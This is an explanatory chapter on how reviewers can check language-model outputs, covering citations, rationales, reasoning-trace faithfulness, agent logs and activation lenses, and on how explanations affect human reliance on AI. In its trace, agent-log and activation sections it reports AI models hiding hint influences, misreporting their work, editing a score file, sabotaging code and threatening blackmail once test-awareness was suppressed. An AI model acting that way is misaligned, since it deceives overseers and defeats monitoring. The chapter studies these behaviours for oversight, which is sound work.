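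Feature attribution is little help to a lawyer checking a language model's summary of a contract. SHAP and LIME divide one number among a short list of features, but a language model writes a summary one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the contract and on everything the model has already written. For a contract of 15,000 tokens and a summary of 400, attributing every summary token to every contract token would produce six million entries. A developer could reduce this number by treating each clause as a single feature and explaining one sentence of the summary at a time. The lawyer might then learn that clause 17 had a strong effect on the sentence about notice periods, but that sentence could still misstate clause 17. If a clause had no effect on any sentence, she wouldn't know whether the model had missed something important or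 rightly skipped standard wording. Attribution is more useful to a developer who wants to know, for example, whether an old email in the prompt affected the summary.

The table lists what a reviewer can look at instead. An *open-weight* model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that define it, so that anyone can run it.

| What the reviewer sees | Where it comes from | What she can check it against | Can a vendor's customer get it? |
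|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | The model points to passages in documents it received | The passages themselves | Yes |
| Rationale on request | The model writes new text after its answer | The document, for the facts in it | Yes |
| Repeated answers | Software sends the same request several times | The document, wherever the answers differ | Yes, but each run costs money |
| Stated confidence | The model writes a number | How often past claims with that number were right | Yes |
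| Reasoning trace | The model writes it before its answer | Whether the answer changes when someone edits the trace or the input | Often only a summary; the full trace with open-weight models |
| Agent log | Software records each action and its result | Records in other systems, such as sent emails | Yes |
| Internal activations | Researchers read the numbers inside the model | Whether the output changes when they alter those numbers | Only with open-weight models |

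Reviewers can use most of these explanation methods today, but reading internal activations is still a research method. Most of what researchers know about reasoning traces comes from full traces, which many vendors don't give their customers.

### Citations to source passages

A citation links a statement in the model's answer to a passage in a document. *Introducing Citations on the Anthropic API* describes software that splits each document into sentences and passes them to the model with the user's request. The model writes an answer with pointers to particular sentences, and the software copies the quoted text from the document. Anthropic guarantees that every pointer is valid, so a lawyer reviewing a contract can be sure that the quoted words are in it. A model that writes references from memory can invent them.

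The guarantee doesn't cover whether the passage supports the claim. Suppose the summary makes eight claims, and the lawyer checks each one.

| Claim in the summary | Clause cited | Does the clause support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The contract lasts three years | 2 | Yes |
| The bank pays £40,000 a quarter | 5 | Yes |
| Prices rise with inflation each April | 6 | Yes |
| The supplier must report data breaches within 72 hours | 11 | Yes |
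| The supplier's liability stops at one year's fees | 14 | Yes |
| Either side can leave with 30 days' notice | 17 | No, the bank must give 90 days |
| English law governs the contract | None | |
| The supplier cannot use subcontractors | None | |

*Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their claims. *Supported coverage* is the share of all claims that have a supporting citation.

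$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{5}{6} \approx 83\%, \qquad \text{supported coverage} = \frac{5}{8} = 62.5\%$$

The bank needs both precision and coverage. If the model had left out the citation to clause 17, precision would have risen to 100% and coverage would have stayed at 62.5%, but the summary would have been no better. A vendor that advertises only precision could raise its figure by citing less.

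Neither figure measures how much of the summary is true. The lawyer searches the contract for the two claims without citations and finds that clause 22 does choose English law, but clause 9 allows subcontractors. Six of the eight claims are therefore correct. The figures treat all claims as equally important, although the mistake about notice could cost the bank more than the other seven claims combined. They also ignore omissions. If the summary doesn't mention that the contract renews for another three years unless the bank objects in time, checking the citations won't reveal it. The lawyer needs her own checklist of terms to look for in every contract.

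A citation can be useful even if it doesn't show how the model produced the claim. For example, a model might tell a lawyer that a deadline is 72 hours and cite clause 11. It might have written "72 hours" because that deadline is common in its training data, and added the citation afterwards. The citation is still useful to the lawyer if clause 11 gives the same deadline.

Any customer of a vendor that offers the feature can get citations, but Simon Willison, a software developer, points out on his weblog that the customer still has to find and supply the relevant documents. If the lawyer's software attaches the 2024 version of the contract, the summary may be out of date even though every citation is correct. Anthropic also tells developers who extract a set of fields from a document to check that each field has a value and a citation, because its software guarantees neither.

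### Rationales written on request

The lawyer can ask the model why it wrote that either side can leave with 30 days' notice. The model will write a fluent answer, perhaps that clause 17 gives a 30-day termination right and that such rights are usually mutual. Any vendor's model will supply this kind of explanation, called a *rationale*. But the rationale is new text, and it need not match the calculation that produced the original sentence. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) note in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that such an explanation describes why the answer is correct, and not necessarily why the model gave it.

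The rationale can still help the lawyer, because she can check its statements against the contract. In this case she would read clause 17 and find that the right isn't mutual. But she can't tell by reading whether the model relied on clause 17. A rationale that agrees with the answer is no evidence that it did, as Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) note in *ExCritique*, a study of explanations from models that answer questions about images.

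The lawyer can find out more by changing the contract. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with themselves, describes a test in which the researcher changes the factors given as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether its behaviour changes as that reasoning implied. The paper uses the test on reasoning traces, but it works for rationales too. The lawyer's colleague in IT could change "30 days" to "45 days" in clause 17 and request the summary again. If the new summary still has 30 days, the figure probably didn't come from clause 17. He should request several summaries of each version, because they may vary by chance.

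The test can expose a stated reason that the model didn't use, but not an influence that the rationale left out, since nobody would know to change it.

### Repeated answers and stated confidence

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. Kim and colleagues cite research in which models often changed their answers when someone challenged them, reworded the question or asked it again. A company can use this variation as a check by requesting the same contract summary five times and marking the claims that differ. If three summaries give the bank 30 days' notice and two give it 90, the lawyer knows to read that clause first. This costs five times as much as a single summary, but it works with any vendor's model.

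Agreement between the five summaries is less informative, because their errors aren't independent. Every run uses the same model and the same contract, so a confusingly drafted clause can lead the model to make the same mistake each time. If the errors were independent, a model that got the notice period wrong in 20% of runs would get it wrong in all five for only about one contract in 3,000, but with shared errors the rate can be higher.

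The language model can also state its confidence in each claim. A stated confidence of 90% is *calibrated* if about 90% of the claims with that figure turn out to be true. The loan model's 0.90 has to meet the same standard, but developers fitted that model to the outcomes of past loans, whereas the language model writes its 90% as more text. The bank can test the language model's calibration by recording each claim's stated confidence and whether the claim was true. If lawyers check 200 claims with a stated confidence of 90% and find that 140 are true, they should treat future claims with that figure as about 70% likely to be true. They would have to repeat the check for a new model or a different type of document.

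*ReFIne* (2025) presents a way to train models to assess whether each step of their reasoning is rigorous and then estimate how likely their final answer is to be correct. The method requires training the model, so the bank can't apply it to a vendor's model that it can only access over the internet.

### Reasoning traces and what they leave out

Many recent models write a *reasoning trace* before they answer. Unlike a rationale written after the answer, the trace can affect what the model answers, which makes it more promising as an explanation. However, parts of the trace may have no effect on the answer, and the answer may depend on factors that are missing from the trace.

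Experiments from 2023 had already found both problems in older models. The main recent evidence starts with a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, and his version has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
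2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. If the model switches to that option, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Check whether the reasoning trace acknowledges the hint.

When hints influenced the models in the Anthropic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces mentioned this only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. According to Young, the study also found that after training made the models exploit hints more often, their traces mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

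Young tested models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, and the hint influenced the model in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. Acknowledgements of the hint appeared in the traces for 70% of these cases, ranging from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate varied little with model size and more with the kind of hint. It was 79% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 54% for those citing a professor, and 36% for those based on the claim that the model had chosen the same answer before.

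These rates are higher than Anthropic's, even for the same model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier study, and his judge counted more responses as acknowledgements. So the improvement from 2025 to 2026 may be smaller than it looks.

The choice of judge alone can greatly change the measured rate of faithfulness. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three automatic judges scored the same 10,276 cases and rated 74%, 83% and 70% of them faithful. The strictest judge checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while simple keyword matching counted any mention of it. For one model, the rates differed by about 31 percentage points. A vendor's claim that its traces are "90% faithful" therefore means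 little unless the vendor also explains how it measured faithfulness.

The lawyer's work contains similar influences. A purchasing manager might paste an email into the request saying that both sides agreed to 30 days. The model could follow the email instead of clause 17, and its trace might discuss only the contract. Suppose this happens with 100 of the bank's 1,000 contracts, and the traces mention the email in 70 of those cases and in no others. Of the 930 traces that don't mention an email, 30 belong to summaries that followed one, so a trace with no mention lowers the chance of this problem from 10% to about 3%. If the traces mentioned only 40% of such influences, the chance would fall only to about 6%. A mention of the email is therefore much stronger evidence of a problem than its absence is evidence against one. Young cites a similar argument by Baker and colleagues, who think traces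 can be very informative for monitoring even when they aren't fully faithful.

Planted hints are artificial, but researchers have also found unfaithful traces without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary benchmark questions and looked for contradictions, such as a model changing its reasoning so that it could give the same answer to two questions with opposite meanings. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not fully faithful. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) is closer to the contract example because it studies summaries that depart from the source document without indicating it. One of its categories of reasoning covers cases where the model argues in its trace for following the document but departs from it in the summary anyway. The lawyer therefore still needs to check the summary, even when the trace shows good intentions.

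Another way to test a trace is to remove a step, which should sometimes change the answer if the model relies on that step. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied this test one sentence at a time to 16 recent models, using short film reviews and school mathematics problems. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary for the answer, and the paper calls such reasoning "decorative". Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason in steps depended more on their traces. Part of the low figure may come from easy tasks, since a model can recognise a negative review without reasoning about it. Removing a sentence would also leave the answer unchanged if another sentence made the same point. The test costs only a dollar or two per model and task, but a company can run it only on reasoning that it can see and edit.

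Other researchers have looked inside models as they reason. Boppana and colleagues (2026), cited in Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found that models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that no longer affects it. No single test can establish whether a trace is faithful, because nobody has a complete record of the model's true reasons to compare it with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers build their "ground truth" for particular tasks, so the results may not carry over to other tasks and models. It also warns that training a model to score better on one measure of faithfulness may not improve its score on another.

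Newer models won't necessarily have more informative reasoning traces. In *Safety overview: GPT‑6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that traces were less useful for monitoring this model than for monitoring its predecessor.

A trace can also be faithful but wrong. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from *validity*, which is whether the reasoning is correct. If the model misread clause 17 and its trace repeats the misreading, the trace is faithful but the reasoning is not valid. This kind of trace is the most useful to the lawyer because it shows her where the error came from.

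### What vendors let customers see

The experiments above mostly used full traces from open-weight models. A company that buys access to a closed model usually gets less. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, says that no setting returns the full trace in readable form. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, and on recent models they have to request it. Anthropic also returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software sends back in later requests but the customer cannot read. An earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, returned its full reasoning, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*.

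OpenAI has a similar policy, according to its *Reasoning models*. It doesn't show the full trace of its hosted models and provides summaries only on request, sometimes after verifying the customer's organisation. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists an encrypted record of the reasoning and an optional summary. A company that needs full traces can use providers such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral, which showed them as of March 2026, according to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026). It can also run OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains.

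Summarising a reasoning trace can lose further information. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a customer can't check this without the original trace. If a trace mentioned an influence 70% of the time and the summary kept 80% of those mentions, the customer would see it 56% of the time.

Reading only the answer reveals even less. In a second paper, Young compares the traces and answers of the same 12 models in 10,506 cases where the model chose the option in the hint. In 55% of them, the trace contained words related to the hint but the answer didn't. Both contained such words in 32% of cases, and neither did in 12%. For gpt-oss-120B, 93% of traces mentioned the hint, but none of its 819 answers did. A bank that kept only this model's answers would discard nearly all the evidence.

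Young suggests that training may cause this gap, because developers often reward only the final answer. His keyword search is a rough method. Some of the keywords, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", could easily appear in a long trace for other reasons. The answers are also much shorter than the traces, so they would leave out many details even without any concealment.

Asking the model to reproduce its reasoning in the answer doesn't overcome these limits, and Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse such a request. The lawyer can still ask for reasons based on the contract, but the answer will be a rationale.

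### Agent logs

Besides writing text, an agent can send an email, change a database or pay an invoice, so a reviewer's first question is often what it did. The reviewer can find out from an *agent log*, which records each tool call and its result in order.

The company can usually make this record itself. To use one of the company's own tools, a model from Anthropic or OpenAI writes a request with the tool's name and inputs. The company's software runs the tool and returns the result, so it can store the request and the result without relying on the model's description of them. If the vendor runs the tool on its own servers, the company depends on the vendor for that part of the log.

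Suppose the bank asks an agent to prepare the renewal of the software contract and send a draft to the purchasing manager. The agent reports that it used the current contract, checked the budget and sent the draft for approval. The log looks like this:

| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the contract register for the supplier | Two files, from 2024 and 2026 |
| 2 | Open the 2024 file | Text of the old contract |
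| 3 | Look up the purchasing budget | Error, the system did not respond |
| 4 | Save a draft renewal | Saved |
| 5 | Email the draft to the supplier's address | Sent |

All three statements in the agent's report are false, and the lawyer can see this without knowing anything about the model. She can also confirm the last step in the bank's email system. No other explanation in this section gives her such independent evidence of what happened.

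The log doesn't show why the agent opened the old file. Anthropic's interface can return short progress updates that some models write between tool calls, and the lawyer could compare each update with the action that follows it. If the agent wrote "checking the budget before drafting" and then drafted without a budget figure, she would know where the task went wrong. But the model writes these updates, so they have the same weaknesses as a rationale.

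A complete log can also be difficult to review, because an agent that works for several hours may make thousands of calls, most of them harmless. The bank can have software flag failed calls, emails to outside addresses and payments above a limit, so that the lawyer starts with those. For the riskiest actions, having the agent ask for her approval first is safer, because a log only records an email after the agent has sent it.

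### Reading a model's internal activations

As a language model processes text, it computes thousands of numbers, called *activations*, for each token at each layer. Researchers who can read these activations may find influences that appear in neither the trace nor the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method called the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which turns activations into a list of words. It measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model goes on to write. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ for the token at position $t$, and let $t'$ be the same position or a later one. The researchers compute

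$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The first formula averages the effect on the final layer over many positions in a thousand sample texts. This removes what is peculiar to one text and leaves the words that these activations generally make the model more likely to write. In the second formula, $W_U$ is the model's table for turning final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The researcher reads the highest-scoring tokens.

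For example, the researchers gave Claude the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" partway through the calculation, although neither the phrase nor the answer, 8, contains that word. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. This is stronger evidence than a trace usually provides, because changing the supposed reason changed the result. In another experiment, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", and the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency changed to those for China.

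Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. When researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, it edited the score file instead. An action log would have shown the edit, but the lens also showed the word "manipulation" as the model typed the false values, which suggests that the edit was more than a mistake. In a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" even when the model's output looked unremarkable.

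In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive. It never did so in the ordinary test, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while it read the scenario. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for these and similar words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. If an agent's activations show that it recognised a company's test, it may behave worse once the company starts using it.

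These selected examples don't show how often the lens would miss a problem or raise a false alarm. Gurnee and colleagues call it an imperfect tool. Its basic version finds only concepts that match a single token, so it could miss "termination for convenience", and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. Someone also has to interpret the words. "Realistic" appeared when Claude Opus 4.6 decided to edit the score file, and Anthropic thinks this probably reflected an intention to make the data look plausible, but the word alone doesn't prove it. For a contract summary, a lawyer couldn't tell from a list containing "notice" and "thirty" whether the bank has to give 30 days' notice or 90.

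The documented use of the lens on a commercial model is Anthropic's own audit, and customers can't switch the lens on themselves. Anthropic has published code for the method and helped set up an online demonstration with open-weight models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* walks through a small example on one of them. A bank with machine learning specialists could try the same on an open-weight model that it runs itself. It can't do this with a vendor's closed model, because the lens requires the model's activations, which the vendor doesn't share.

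## How explanations affect human judgement

An explanation can describe a model faithfully without improving a loan officer's decisions. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving people tasks with known answers. One group sees only a model's advice, another sees the same advice with an explanation, and the researchers compare the two groups' decisions.

### Measuring reliance

Suppose the bank gives the officer 100 old applications whose outcomes it knows. He writes down his own decision on each one, then sees the model's decision and makes a final choice. Two measures describe how he handles disagreement. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which he switched, out of those where his first decision was wrong and the model's was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which he kept his first decision, out of those where it was right and the model's was wrong.

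| First decisions | Cases | What the officer does | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40 | Keeps his decision | 40 |
| Only the model right | 40 | Switches in 30 | 30 |
| Only the officer right | 10 | Holds firm in 4 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps his decision | 0 |

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{30}{40} = 0.75, \qquad \text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{4}{10} = 0.40$$

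His final accuracy is 74%. He would have scored 50% alone, so the model helped him a great deal, but he would have scored 80% by accepting every output. If he had held firm in all ten cases where only he was right, he would only have matched the model. To beat it, he would also have had to switch more often when he was wrong.

Accuracy alone can't show whether the officer notices the model's mistakes. If he had switched in 34 of the 40 cases and never held firm, he would also have scored 74%, without catching any errors. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, point out that in experiments, too, accuracy can rise because people take more good advice or because they get better at telling good advice from bad.

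Many studies instead measure overreliance as the share of the model's wrong outputs that people accept. The officer accepts 16 of the model's 20 wrong decisions, including ten he would have got wrong anyway, so his overreliance is 80%. Self-reliance leaves out those ten and is 0.40 for the same behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found that researchers have not agreed on which measure to use.

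In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people 20 questions each about meal planning for people with diabetes, and recorded their answers before and after an AI suggestion. The AI was right for 1,674 of the 2,160 answers (77.5%), but people's accuracy rose only from 64.6% to 67.5%. The published counts give a relative AI reliance of 0.42 (200 of 481) and a relative self-reliance of 0.54 (109 of 203). People kept 281 wrong answers after a right suggestion and abandoned 94 right answers after a wrong one, so they lost more accuracy by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, although the paper stresses overreliance.

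A bank that wants these figures for its own officers needs many cases where the model is wrong. With only ten such cases, a measured self-reliance of 0.40 is compatible with a true value from about 0.17 to 0.69.

### Explanations compared with a confidence score

In early experiments, people made better decisions with a model and its explanations than alone, but this didn't necessarily mean that the explanations worked. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the models in those experiments were much more accurate than the people. In a study on spotting fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the model 75%, and the model alone 87%. Anything that made people agree with such a model more often would have raised their accuracy, whether or not they understood the explanation.

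Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. More than 1,500 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where *crowd workers* do short tasks for pay, with about 100 in each condition. Everyone with AI help saw the model's recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was a set of highlighted words or phrases chosen by LIME or by an expert, and for logic questions it was a short written argument. Participants learned after each item whether they had been right, and they earned bonuses for accuracy.

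On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82%. When they saw the model's recommendation and confidence, they scored 89%, higher than either people or the model alone. When they also saw highlights explaining the model's answer, they scored 88%, which was not a statistically significant difference. On the other two tasks, adding explanations also did not significantly improve scores compared with showing the model's confidence, even when experts wrote the explanations.

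The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations for the recommended answer led people to accept more of the model's recommendations, which made them more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. Most people could see those mistakes without help, which may have made them wary of the model.

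The researchers also tried showing evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with these recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve, since doubting a recommendation only helps if they can then find the right answer.

The researchers coded a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had used the AI. Of the 138 descriptions that mentioned the explanations, only 17 described using them to check the model's reasoning, while 29 described using them to read faster.

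According to Mishra and colleagues' summary, a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022), which combined the results of many experiments, found that AI assistance improved people's performance but that adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve it further. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) used a stricter test in their meta-analysis of 74 studies. They asked whether people with AI did better than either the people or the AI alone, a result they call *synergy*. The officer in the 100 cases would fail this test because he scored 74% and the model scored 80%. On average, the combinations in the studies also failed it, and neither explanations nor confidence scores changed that. Combinations did pass when people were better than the AI to begin with.

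### When checking costs less than redoing the task

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes a reason for these disappointing results. People can accept the model's answer, which takes almost no effort, or work to find out whether it is right. They are more likely to check the answer if an explanation makes checking much easier. If checking the explanation takes as long as doing the task, it gives them no reason to check.

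Five experiments with 731 participants used mazes to test how explanations affect human judgement. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Anyone who followed the path could find the mistake without solving the maze.

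In the first experiment, the highlighted path made no difference to overreliance when the mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares). It reduced overreliance when the mazes were hard (50 by 50 squares) and took much more effort to solve without help. The researchers had predicted a reduction for medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) but didn't find one.

The second experiment replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right". These contained the same information, but people had to trace the steps themselves. Overreliance was higher than with the highlighted path and about the same as with no explanation. In a small third experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. In the fourth, people relied less on wrong answers when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

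The last experiment measured how much people valued explanations. They repeatedly chose between solving a maze for 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and solving it for fewer credits with the suggestion and an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put a similar trade-off into a formula. Let $P_{\text{model}}$ be the chance that the model is right and $P_{\text{person}}$ the chance that the person would be right after doing the work. The work costs $\lambda$ in effort, a right decision earns $\gamma$, and a wrong one costs $\beta$. Someone who weighs these rationally accepts the model's output whenever

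$$P_{\text{model}} \ge P_{\text{person}} - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

Suppose the loan officer would be right 90% of the time after a full review, and the model is right 80% of the time. The review costs him effort that he values at £3, and the difference between a right and a wrong decision is worth £20 to him. The right-hand side is 0.90 − 3/20 = 0.75, which is below the model's 0.80, so he accepts the model's output even though he would be right more often after a review. If an explanation cut the cost of an equally good review to £1, the right-hand side would rise to 0.85 and he would do the review. Tripling the stakes to £60 would have the same effect.

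The stakes in the formula are the officer's own. A wrong refusal may cost the applicant far more than £20, but this affects the officer's choice only if he cares about it or the bank holds him responsible.

### Making people think before they see the advice

Another approach is to make people less likely to accept AI advice automatically. A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. Doctors used these steps before researchers applied them to AI advice.

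Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 crowd workers. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. The six conditions were:

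- no AI
- suggestions and explanations shown at once
- the same, with a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain
- suggestions shown only when the participant clicked a button
- suggestions shown after the participant had made a first choice
- suggestions shown after a 30-second wait

Taken together, the last three designs, the forcing functions, reduced overreliance compared with the two that showed everything at once. But people still accepted some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that the forcing functions in this experiment also reduced reliance on correct suggestions.

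People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so if a bank let its officers choose their own screen, they might choose the one that helped them least. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

When the bank measured reliance using the 100 old applications, it also asked the officer to decide before seeing the advice, so the test itself may make him more careful. If he normally sees the 0.90 first, his self-reliance in daily work could be lower than in the test.

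Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of support in their diabetes experiment, with 18 people in each group. Showing confidence levels improved accuracy, but reflective questions from the AI and requests for the user's own feedback did not. The experiment is weak evidence about explanations because the groups were small and the paper is inconsistent about whether the written or the visual explanations helped.

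### Paying for independent judgement

The formula from Holstein and colleagues suggests changing the reward instead of the explanation. They tested this with 180 people who had five minutes to label up to 30 distorted photographs. Participants saw the model's label and confidence, but no explanation, and either accepted the label or chose one themselves from 16 categories.

One group earned 6p for every correct label. A second earned 3p, plus a fixed bonus of 3p if they had solved the image themselves. A third also earned 3p, plus a targeted bonus of 6p for solving images on which the model had low confidence.

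| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labels accepted without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy on all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people are better than the model | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses clearly made people accept fewer labels. The effect on accuracy is much less certain. The overall gain in accuracy from the targeted bonus was about a tenth of a standard deviation, and 60 people per group would normally be too few to distinguish a gain that small from chance. The paper reports it as highly significant, but only after giving more weight to participants with more precise results. People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly and reported a higher mental load. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed suggests that they got about 15 images right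 each, compared with 16 for people with no bonus.

Another problem with the fixed bonus was that people often chose to solve an image and then entered the model's label, at a rate of 45%, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some of these matches must have been honest agreement, but several participants admitted entering the model's label for the money. A bank that rewarded officers for every "independent assessment" on file could expect many assessments that repeat the model's reasons.

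### Learning from outcomes

People may also fail to use explanations well because nobody tells them when the explanations were misleading. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 studies in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and records whether participants were told the right answer after each case. Only ten studies had conditions with this *outcome feedback*. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

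Berger and colleagues measured synergy in standard deviations, with zero meaning that people with AI did as well as either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Synergy was higher in the conditions with feedback than in those without, and the difference was largest where people also had explanations.

| Conditions with explanations | Results available | Estimated synergy | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
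| With outcome feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Explanations without feedback were associated with worse results from people and AI together than from the better of the two alone. When people had both explanations and feedback, the estimated difference was positive, but its range included zero. Feedback made no clear difference when people had no explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

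None of the 74 studies compared the same task with and without feedback, so the studies that gave feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants who had feedback and explanations beat the model, but so did participants who had feedback and only a confidence score. The explanations therefore can't have been responsible for the synergy in that experiment.

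Loan officers get little feedback of this kind, because defaults can take years to appear and refused applicants have no repayments to observe. A bank could instead have officers practise on old cases with known outcomes, although most of these would be loans that earlier officers approved.

### Sources, contradictions and agreement

Language models write fluent explanations, which makes them easy to read and hard to doubt. Kim and colleagues studied the effect of these explanations in an experiment with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's answers in advance and varied whether each one was correct, included an explanation, and included clickable sources. Each participant saw a mixture.

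Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People given an explanation, sources or both were also more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. This is worrying when the answer is wrong, because a follow-up question might have exposed the mistake.

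People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This result comes from only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. The contradictions had arisen naturally instead of being added at random, so something else about those three questions could have made people suspicious.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people. Longer explanations from a language model made participants more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

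Mishra and colleagues studied a different signal, whether separate parts of an AI system agree. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from a system that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some people saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the system's separate assessment from each source. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time both when the two assessments agreed and when they conflicted.

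People who saw the two assessments agree followed the advice more often, although agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. People who saw them conflict didn't change their behaviour. Ignoring the conflicts was reasonable in this experiment, because the advice was just as accurate when they occurred. In many real systems a conflict is a warning, so ignoring it could be harmful. Written explanations also made people follow both right and wrong advice more often. This still raised their accuracy, as one would expect when three-quarters of the advice is right.

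When the application form and the credit records both point to a refusal, a loan officer could mistake them for independent evidence, even though both may contain the same wrongly recorded missed payment.

### How well the cost of checking explains the results

Vasconcelos and colleagues predict that an explanation will reduce overreliance when it makes verifying the output easier than redoing the task. The table applies that prediction to results from several experiments.

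| What people saw | What the account predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path in a hard maze | Less overreliance, because following a line is much easier than solving the maze | As predicted |
| Highlighted path in a medium maze | Some reduction | No clear reduction |
| Written directions for a maze | Little benefit, because following them is hard work | As predicted |
| Clickable sources for a factual answer | Less overreliance, because a source can settle the question | As predicted |
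| Highlighted words in a beer review | No change, because reading the whole review is quick | More wrong answers accepted |
| Two assessments that agree | No change, because agreement gives people nothing to check | More advice accepted, right or wrong |

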